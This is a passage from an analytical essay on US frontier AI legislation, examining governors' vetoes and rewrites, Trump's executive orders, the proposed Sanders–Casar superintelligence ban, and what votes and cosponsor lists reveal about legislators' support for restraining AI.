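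The other senators' silence is no more informative. Once Paul had objected, those who agreed with him could keep their positions private and let him take the criticism for opposing a safety measure, much as the Republicans who liked the moratorium had hoped to do through a voice vote. Senators who supported Kennedy could not put that on record, because the request ended without a vote.

Senators can also object to a bill for reasons that have little to do with it. In Senate floor proceedings from April 2026, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), a senator threatened to block Paul's bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, until Paul lifted his hold on what the senator called the "Spy Fridge" bill. The senator said the other 99 senators supported that bill. Paul gave reasons connected to AI when he objected to Kennedy's bill, so bargaining is a less likely explanation there, but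 an objection without an accompanying speech would be almost impossible to interpret.

The requests are more useful as evidence about the people who made them. Kennedy asked for immediate passage of a bill he was just introducing, a request with little chance of success, and turned down the study he was offered instead. That is close to what Mayhew calls position taking. It also shows that a conservative Republican from a state with no large AI developer saw some advantage in publicly demanding a limit on AI, two days after the president of his own party said it needed no guardrails except a strong president.

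An objection blocks a bill from passing by unanimous consent, but Thune could still have brought either bill to the floor through the ordinary process. That would have required 60 votes to end debate and taken days of a crowded schedule. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, according to several who were there. The leadership decided not to give these bills floor time, so no senator had to vote on them.

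## Vetoes, rewrites and White House opposition

No federal frontier AI bill reached a floor vote, so President Trump has not had to sign or veto one. Three governors have faced that choice, and two of them wanted less regulation than their legislatures had passed. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in California, and Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 without changes. All three governors are Democrats, and Democratic legislatures passed all three bills, so party does not explain why two of the governors objected.

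### Newsom's objections to SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill chose which models to cover by the cost and computing power of their training. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something basic would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

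Newsom also objected that SB 1047 had come before an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. He wanted rules based on that analysis.

Newsom supported regulation in principle. He agreed with Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks.

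The argument about size is a weak reason for having no law, because if small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover more models. Newsom would presumably answer that strict duties on the wrong models hold back useful work without making anyone safer. He hints at this concern early in his message, when he notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and again at the end, when he warns against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

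### Why Newsom signed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their 2025 report was the empirical study he had asked for. In a joint statement in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the three said the new law moved the state towards the report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify".

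Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. He said the law balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive, and his office presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which addresses his argument that rules must keep pace with the technology.

But SB 53 does not address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It keeps the earlier bill's computing threshold and adds a test of company revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is. It also does not distinguish between basic and high-risk uses. Neither bill would cover a small, specialised model, even a dangerous one.

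The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Newsom cared mostly about how strict the bills' requirements were. A crude threshold does little harm when the companies it covers only have to publish plans and report incidents, but it does more when they also face audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on risky releases. On this reading, his stated reasons were sincere but depended on how strict the requirements were, and he would probably have vetoed a second bill with the same requirements even if it had covered a better-chosen set of models.

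### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the bill went to Governor Hochul only in December. New York governors can delay a decision by waiting to request a bill. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the RAISE Act would have died if Hochul had not acted by the end of the year. Killing a bill by leaving it unsigned is called a pocket veto.

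Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill's whole text with wording almost identical to SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, and the sponsors at first refused it. The two sides reached a deal after legislative leaders won back some stronger provisions, and she signed the bill on December 19. The legislature would pass the agreed changes the following year as a chapter amendment.

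| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as rewritten | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Bar on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
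| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| New oversight office | No | Yes | No |

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval message, which criticised the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the ban, which depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable". But instead of asking for a clearer definition, Hochul had the ban removed. Lack of specificity also doesn't explain why the maximum penalties fell by 90%.

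The change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold affects who must comply. Route Fifty points out that many AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue. A company could therefore train a very capable model and avoid most of the law's duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, called the result "the strongest law in the country". Berman and Oberfield concluded that it did not go substantively further than SB 53. Gounardes was right about some details. Developers must report an incident as soon as they reasonably believe one has happened, and their plans must describe in detail how they will "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had asked how they would "approach" them. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, so New York could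 tighten some requirements without another legislative vote. But Berman and Oberfield are right about the main duties. The rewrite moved the RAISE Act from the fourth step on the scale of restraint (a conditional ban on release) to the first (publishing and reporting).

### The same 58–1 for a milder law

The Senate approved the chapter amendment 58–1 on January 28, 2026, the same tally as the original bill. The Senate transcript shows no debate. The Assembly passed it on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the timeline in AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, which gives no Assembly tally. Berman and Oberfield had expected the original act to become enforceable 90 days after signing, on March 19. If so, the ban on risky releases was in force for about a week before the rewrite replaced it.

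The senators' choice in January was almost the reverse of their choice in June. Hochul had already signed the original act, so rejecting the amendment would have left the ban in place. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, the original act is at 4, the rewrite at 2 and no law at 0. In June, if senators ignored the chance of a rewrite, they were choosing between 0 and 4, and those whose preferred strictness was above 2 should have voted yes. In January they were choosing between 4 and 2, and those who preferred anything below 3 should have voted yes. A senator who sincerely voted yes both times would therefore have to prefer a law between 2 and 3, and it is hard to believe that nearly the whole Senate did.

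More likely, senators were keeping their side of a bargain. If they had voted down the amendment after Hochul signed the act, she would have had little reason to trust the next such deal. These deals are common in New York. According to the transcript, at least nine of the 16 other bills the Senate voted on in the same run of the calendar were tied to laws passed in 2025. Senators who said nothing were also counted as voting yes, as they had been in June.

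The only opponent was Mark Walczyk, the Republican who had questioned Gounardes about AI labels the previous year. He also voted against nine of the other 16 bills, casting the only no vote on five of them, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI. Jeremy Cooney, the only senator to oppose the original act, was presiding and was not among the noes, so the Secretary presumably counted him as a yes. His two votes fit a preference for milder rules.

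The January vote shows that no senator was willing to oppose the amendment to keep the ban, even though a no vote carried little risk because the amendment was certain to pass. The June vote therefore looks like weak evidence that senators cared about the ban in particular.

### Pritzker's signature in Illinois

Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, within about two months of its passage. He had already said he planned to, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. He could have demanded a rewrite, as Hochul did, because Illinois governors have an amendatory veto, which lets them send a bill back with specific changes. Instead, he accepted the outside audits that legislators in California and New York had dropped from their bills.

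At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law. He said many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. He also said AI could bring growth and improve people's lives if managed properly, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*.

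Signing SB 315 was an easier decision than the one Newsom faced in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, it did not stop companies from releasing anything, and other governors had already signed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law closely follows SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, and that the audits are one of its few distinctive features. Another is a provision that limits regulation by barring Illinois cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

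### Could the legislatures have overridden a veto?

California and New York require two thirds of all members in each chamber to override a veto, and Illinois requires three fifths. A missing vote has the same effect as a no vote, because the threshold is based on the number of seats.

| Bill and chamber | Votes needed to override | Yes votes on final passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate | 27 of 40 | 30 | +3 |
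| SB 1047, California Assembly | 54 of 80 | 48 | −6 |
| SB 53, California Senate | 27 of 40 | 29 | +2 |
| SB 53, California Assembly | 54 of 80 | 59 | +5 |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate | 42 of 63 | 58 | +16 |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly | 100 of 150 | 119 | +19 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate | 36 of 59 | 52 | +16 |
| SB 315, Illinois House | 71 of 118 | 110 | +39 |

SB 1047 was the only one of these bills that a governor vetoed, and the only one that passed without enough votes to override a veto. Its supporters in the Assembly were six votes short. They could in principle have found those votes without changing anyone's mind, because nine Democrats had not voted. But seven of the nine were at work that day and chose not to take a position on the bill, so they were unlikely to vote to override their own governor.

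In New York, both chambers passed the bill with more votes than an override required, but the Senate's margin was less secure than it looks. Democrats held 41 seats there, one short of the 42 needed, so an override would have required at least one Republican even if every Democrat voted for it. Republicans had supported the bill in June, and some might have welcomed the chance to defeat a Democratic governor. But the 58 Senate votes came from a procedure that counted senators who said nothing as supporters, whereas in an override they would have had to defy Hochul openly.

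### Why overrides are rare

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Legislators regularly pass bills with more than two-thirds of the vote and then accept a veto, largely because voting to override puts them in a different position than voting for the bill did.

Legislators who defy a governor put their other goals at risk, because every member has bills that need a signature and projects that need money in the budget. In New York, Hochul had hundreds of other bills to decide on in 2025, which gave her many chances to reward or punish members. The spatial model can include this penalty in the same way as a leader's reward, with the sign reversed. For a bill at 3 with current law at 0, the cutpoint is 1.5. If opposing the governor carries a penalty of 6, the cutpoint on the override rises to 2.5. A member at 2 then votes for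 the bill in August and against the override in October, even though the member's views on AI haven't changed.

Governors also benefit from the legislative calendar. Newsom issued his veto after the legislature had finished regular work for its two-year session, and every Assembly seat was on the ballot that November. To attempt an override, leaders would have had to call members back from their campaigns for a public fight within their own party. In New York, Hochul could have let the RAISE Act expire unsigned at the end of the year, leaving legislators no veto message to vote on.

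The lack of an override attempt is poor evidence about individual members, because there was no roll call and many supporters of SB 1047 may have wanted an override vote. It is better evidence about the leaders, who decided that restraining frontier developers was not worth an open conflict with the governor. California's leaders were also short of votes and could expect another chance the next year, which Wiener took.

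New York's leaders were in a stronger position, with large majorities on paper, but they still gave up the ban, the spending threshold and most of the penalties. Rather than take Hochul's first offer, they held out for the 72-hour deadline and the oversight office. So they were willing to bargain for some restraint, but apparently not to risk losing the bill over the ban.

### Trump's orders and the voluntary accord

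Trump has opposed state AI laws more directly than either governor opposed their own legislature's bills. On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking those laws, he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and called for limits on federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that did not comply with a planned national framework. Ted Cruz's failed moratorium had used the same broadband programme as leverage.

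An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge, and Berman and Oberfield called the viability of such lawsuits an open question. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July.

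In his next major order, on June 2, 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government check their most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. An earlier version had allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

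The reviews are voluntary, and the order creates no licence or permit. Compulsory reviews would come close to prior government approval, the fifth step of the scale. The order's opening section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American success partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

On September 29, while Senate talks on a safety bill were stalling, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee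 to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

On paper, these promises resemble the audits in Illinois's law. But Illinois's attorney general can sue a developer, while a company that breaks the accord faces only embarrassment. Some of the companies were already doing what they promised. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

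The accord said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting and offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The accord gave members of Congress who did not want to vote on a safety bill a convenient reason to wait.

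### The prospect of a federal veto

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which makes a floor vote on frontier AI much more likely. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that Trump may have to reconsider that promise for AI bills, since AI is one of the few subjects with bipartisan support.

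Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. That is 72 more votes than the 218 needed to pass a bill in the House, but only seven more than the 60 most bills already need to end debate in the Senate.

Trump might sign a bill that gave him something he wanted. In June 2026 the White House offered to support several online safety measures in return for blocking state AI laws, and a frontier bill could be part of a similar trade. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomes the veto threat because it gives Democrats a reason to write lighter rules.

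The veto threat will also make the next federal roll calls harder to interpret, whether Democrats pass a strict bill they expect Trump to reject or soften one to get his signature. An override attempt would be the most informative vote, because members would know that their votes could make the bill law and that voting yes meant defying the president.

### Different interests and economic blame

Governors and presidents may be more reluctant than legislators to restrain AI because they deal with the whole industry and need statewide or national support, while most legislators represent districts without a frontier developer. The governors' decisions closely matched the leading developers' positions. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Anthropic had not supported the original RAISE Act, but both it and OpenAI backed the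 version Hochul agreed to, according to Andrews. Both also supported SB 315, which Pritzker left unchanged.

This pattern suggests that developers influenced the outcomes, but the bills they disliked were also the strict ones. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both barred risky releases, and a governor who thought such bans were bad policy would have made the same decisions without any lobbying. The Trump order that was scaled back after calls from industry figures is more direct evidence of influence, although Mitchell's account of those calls is second-hand.

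A related explanation is that executives take the blame if the economy suffers, because a governor signs a bill alone while a legislator casts one vote among many. Newsom's office took pride in the industry when he signed SB 53, noting that California had 15.7% of US job postings in AI in 2024, compared with 8.8% in Texas and 5.8% in New York. The outcomes fit this explanation. Newsom, the governor with the most to lose, vetoed a bill, Hochul rewrote one, and Pritzker, whose state has no AI industry on California's scale, signed one with audits. However, three governors are too few to establish a pattern, and they were deciding on different bills.

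Newsom's two decisions are a better test because his state's stake in AI was much the same in both years. He vetoed the first bill and signed the second, which imposed milder duties and met less opposition from developers. Fear of economic damage could explain the change only if he judged the damage by how strict each bill was or how strongly companies objected. In that case, the economic explanation predicts almost the same decisions as the one about interests, so these cases can't show which is right.

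When he announced the accord, Trump also tied AI to the economy, predicting that the technology would produce "unbelievable growth". Investors have since reacted sharply to politics. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms.

### Did legislators expect someone to stop them?

The remaining explanation is that legislators create the gap. If they expect an executive to block or soften a bill, they can vote for strict rules and take the credit while leaving the executive to protect the industry. Executives would then look reluctant only because legislators had passed the hard decision to them.

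Votes in California and Illinois suggest that members did not generally rely on governors to veto these bills. If they had, they should have voted yes most readily when a veto looked likely, but California's Assembly Democrats did the opposite. Seven of them voted against SB 1047, which prominent Democrats had asked Newsom to veto, and another nine did not vote. None voted against SB 53, which carried out the recommendations of Newsom's own experts. SB 53's milder text explains some of the difference, but members clearly did not treat their votes on SB 1047 as inconsequential. The Illinois votes don't fit the veto explanation either, since legislators passed the audits by huge margins and the governor signed them unchanged.

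The argument that lawmakers vote for strict AI bills because they expect the governor to weaken them has some plausibility only in New York. Governors there routinely rewrite bills, and legislators rushed through a ban, which the Senate later removed without debate. But few senators seem to have studied the bill closely enough in June to be counting on Hochul to remove the ban. Inattention explains the two 58–1 votes at least as well as an expectation that she would.

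## Pausing or capping frontier training: bills without votes

No US legislative chamber or committee appears to have held a recorded vote on pausing, capping or banning frontier training as of early December 2026. Such measures are the sixth and strictest step on the scale of restraint. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act came closest. They barred risky releases but did not limit how large a model a company could train.

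It is hard to rule out a vote somewhere in Congress or the 50 state legislatures, because a state committee could have voted on a little-known bill or resolution without attracting attention. But a floor vote in Congress on pausing AI would almost certainly have made national news.

### From data centres to superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, first tried to slow AI development indirectly. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records its referral to the Commerce Committee. Sanders said the bill was meant to slow the technology's advance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026).

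The findings in a draft published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) show where the idea came from. They quote an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a later call, backed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. S. 4214 would have done neither directly. Companies could have kept training models in their existing data centres, though a long moratorium would eventually have limited their computing power.

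On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill aimed at the models themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* said the bill was meant to stop companies from building machines that people cannot control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23.

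### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

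Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the summary could have covered a product already on sale, because it included systems that only match human performance.

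A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI systems. Stan reports that the bill defines these as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws, so the pause would cover more models than either. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take months or years.

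After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These requirements belong to the fifth step of the scale, prior government approval. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system, so a member voting on the whole text could not accept one without the others.

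People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The state frontier laws rely on civil penalties.

Reports on the bill's introduction name no sponsors besides Sanders in the Senate and Casar in the House. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, said the current path would most likely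 end in an existential catastrophe.

### Would the bill outlaw models already in use?

The most serious objection to the drafting is to a third prohibition, which covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of the six.

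In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the bill would make current models illegal, citing the sponsors' press release. It said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned abilities. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done.

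Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Because smaller and specialised systems could continue, this addresses the fear of a total shutdown, but not Schlangen's objection about the leading general-purpose models.

The sponsors' summary partly answers this. Under the bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which suggests that a company could keep a model after altering it. Removal may be practical for some capabilities, but it would be much harder for AI research, because a model good enough at programming and mathematics to be useful elsewhere will also be useful for building other models. The sponsors may have covered today's most capable models deliberately, if they think those models are already too dangerous.

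### Objections from people who favour regulation

Some critics wanted strict rules but thought this bill went too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

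A legislator who agreed with Marcus would support two of the bill's main parts but might still vote against it. In the roll call, that vote would look the same as one from a colleague who opposes all AI regulation.

Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump made a similar argument about competition that week, saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...". That is a good argument for binding rules over promises, but it doesn't settle what the United States should do if Chinese developers carry on.

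The bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide and to use tools such as export controls. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington when the bill came out. But the domestic pause would begin before any agreement existed, so a member who would support a joint pause with China could reasonably vote no.

### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

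In November, Casar proposed starting with a smaller bill targeting recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Casar posted "Ban RSI" online a day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

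In an interview released on November 11, Casar said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes, Reason reports. The restriction would last until people had better control of the situation. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced broader legislation that would include a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Two years earlier, he was among the House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, a milder measure.

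The spatial model shows why a narrower bill could attract more votes. If current law is at 0 on a scale of strictness, the full Sanders–Casar bill at 10 and a ban on self-improvement at 6, the cutpoint between no and yes votes is 5 for the full bill and 3 for the ban. A member at 4, who wants much stricter rules than exist now, would vote against the full bill and for the ban. A yes vote on a bill as strict as the full one is therefore strong evidence of support for restraint, but a no vote is weak evidence of opposition to it.

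Casar's narrower bill would still need a workable definition. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the first precursor trait, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen notes that people could argue over whether doubling the speed of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. A ban on any automation would cover ordinary coding tools, while a ban on fully autonomous research might not yet apply to anyone. Voting for one would be very different from voting for the other, even if headlines described both as a ban on self-improving AI.

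### Votes on data centres and chips

Legislators have voted on the physical inputs to AI, which might seem a good substitute for a vote on training. Frontier developers need data centres, so a moratorium in enough states would slow them. Maine's legislature passed a temporary moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

But state debates over data centres are mostly about electricity prices, water and the costs to nearby towns. A legislator could vote for a moratorium because of power bills, without any concern about superintelligence, or could fear superintelligence and still vote no because a company would simply build in another state. Data centres also run finished models and store ordinary business data, so a moratorium affects much more than training. According to Axios, Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both oppose data centres,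 which suggests how varied opponents' motives can be.

Sanders's federal moratorium would have made a better test, because it tied construction to AI safety legislation and companies could not have avoided it by moving to another state. But members would still have been voting partly on construction jobs and electricity.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. These results may influence legislators who want to be re-elected, but they aren't votes by legislators. Someone who votes against a local data centre may also have no objection to the company training the same model elsewhere.

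Congress has voted on AI chips, mainly to limit what China can buy. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77–20 for its fiscal year 2026 defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, but Congress left it out of the final law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China.

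The committee vote is easier to interpret than the Senate's, because senators were also voting on the rest of the defense budget. Neither vote shows support for restraining American developers. The GAIN AI Act could have helped them train larger models by giving them first claim on scarce chips, so members who wanted the United States to win an AI race had good reason to support it. Export controls restrain AI development generally only when combined with limits at home, as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

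### How much a list of cosponsors can show

Without a roll call, the number of cosponsors is the most obvious measure of support. Members can cosponsor a bill even if leaders have held it in committee, so this measure avoids the worst effect of agenda control. Cosponsoring is also a deliberate act that ties a member to a specific text.

A short list of cosponsors is much harder to interpret than a long one. Members may stay off a bill because they oppose it, because nobody asked them, because they are waiting for changes or because they don't want to annoy a committee chair. A bill can therefore have far more support than its cosponsor list indicates. One Republican senator had cosponsored Illinois's SB 315 before the vote, and at least 12 voted for it.

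If a bill has N supporters and each cosponsors it with probability s, the expected number of cosponsors is sN. Five cosponsors would suggest about 10 supporters if s is 0.5, and about 50 if s is 0.1. We don't know s, and it varies with how long a bill has been open for signatures and how hard its sponsors have worked to collect them.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on federal testing, which is fairly moderate, offers a limited comparison. After about nine months, its cosponsors still came from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It therefore had at most four cosponsors, only one of whom sat on the 28-member Commerce Committee. So a short list of sponsors does not distinguish a ban on superintelligence from a milder testing bill.

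A long list of cosponsors can mislead too. Members risk little by cosponsoring a bill that has no chance of passing, so they can do it just to take a public position, as they can with a vote. Cosponsor counts also leave out opponents. If 40 House members cosponsored a pause bill, the list would show that a pause had a substantial following, but not whether the other 395 members were mildly doubtful or firmly opposed.

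Signing a discharge petition would be stronger evidence. If 218 members sign, the petition forces a bill out of committee and towards a House floor vote. The signatures are public. A member who signs is defying the leaders who control the schedule and may bring about a vote.

### Low support, closed agendas or too little time

Support in Congress for a pause is probably low. Members had failed to agree on much weaker rules, and the September bill began with one named sponsor in each chamber. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass. Even Casar, who had the most reason to be optimistic about it, was looking for a narrower bill within two months.

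However, the bill would probably not have received a vote even if many more members had liked it. Republican leaders controlled both chambers and did not schedule floor votes on federal testing, emergency shutdown orders or published safety plans. Since they kept both mild and strict proposals off the floor, the lack of a vote on a pause is weak evidence that members liked strict proposals less than mild ones.

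The bill was also only about ten weeks old by early December, and the midterm campaign had taken up much of that time. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had waited more than a year without a vote. Newness is a weaker explanation for the absence of votes on the data-centre moratorium, which had been before the Senate since March, and on the idea of a pause, which researchers had been promoting since 2023.

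It does not explain the states' record well either. State legislatures had considered frontier AI bills since 2024, often under leaders who were willing to regulate, but they chose milder measures. This may partly reflect limited power rather than unwillingness to go further. A developer could avoid a California training ban by moving the work to Texas, but it would have more difficulty avoiding California's disclosure rules if it wanted customers there.

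Republican leaders' control of the agenda is enough to explain why Congress has not voted on a pause, whatever the level of support. That explanation will weaken in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and the pending bills lapse. If Casar reintroduces a ban and Democratic leaders also keep it off the floor, that would be better evidence that a pause lacks support within the party, or at least that its leaders do not want their members to have to vote on one.

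## What legislators said, and what their votes cost them

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on a pause or any other binding duty for frontier developers, so most of the evidence about individual members comes from what they have said. In September 2026, after current and former Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill off humanity within a decade, members of both parties called for safeguards in the days before the House left for its election recess.

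### Congress in September 2026

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter urging Speaker Mike Johnson to recall the House at once and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards (Solender, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, 2026). In it, he imagined children reading a post-apocalyptic history called "Why Congress Slept". Members of both parties had proposed staying in session that week, but the 107 members who had signed the letter by September 16 were all Democrats (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026).

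The letter mentioned the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act but did not specifically ask for a vote on either. The Democrats wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need to act, as quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). A signature therefore shows that a member preferred some new rule to none, but not how much restraint that member would support. The letter also had no procedural force, and its 107 signatures were just under half the number a discharge petition needs.

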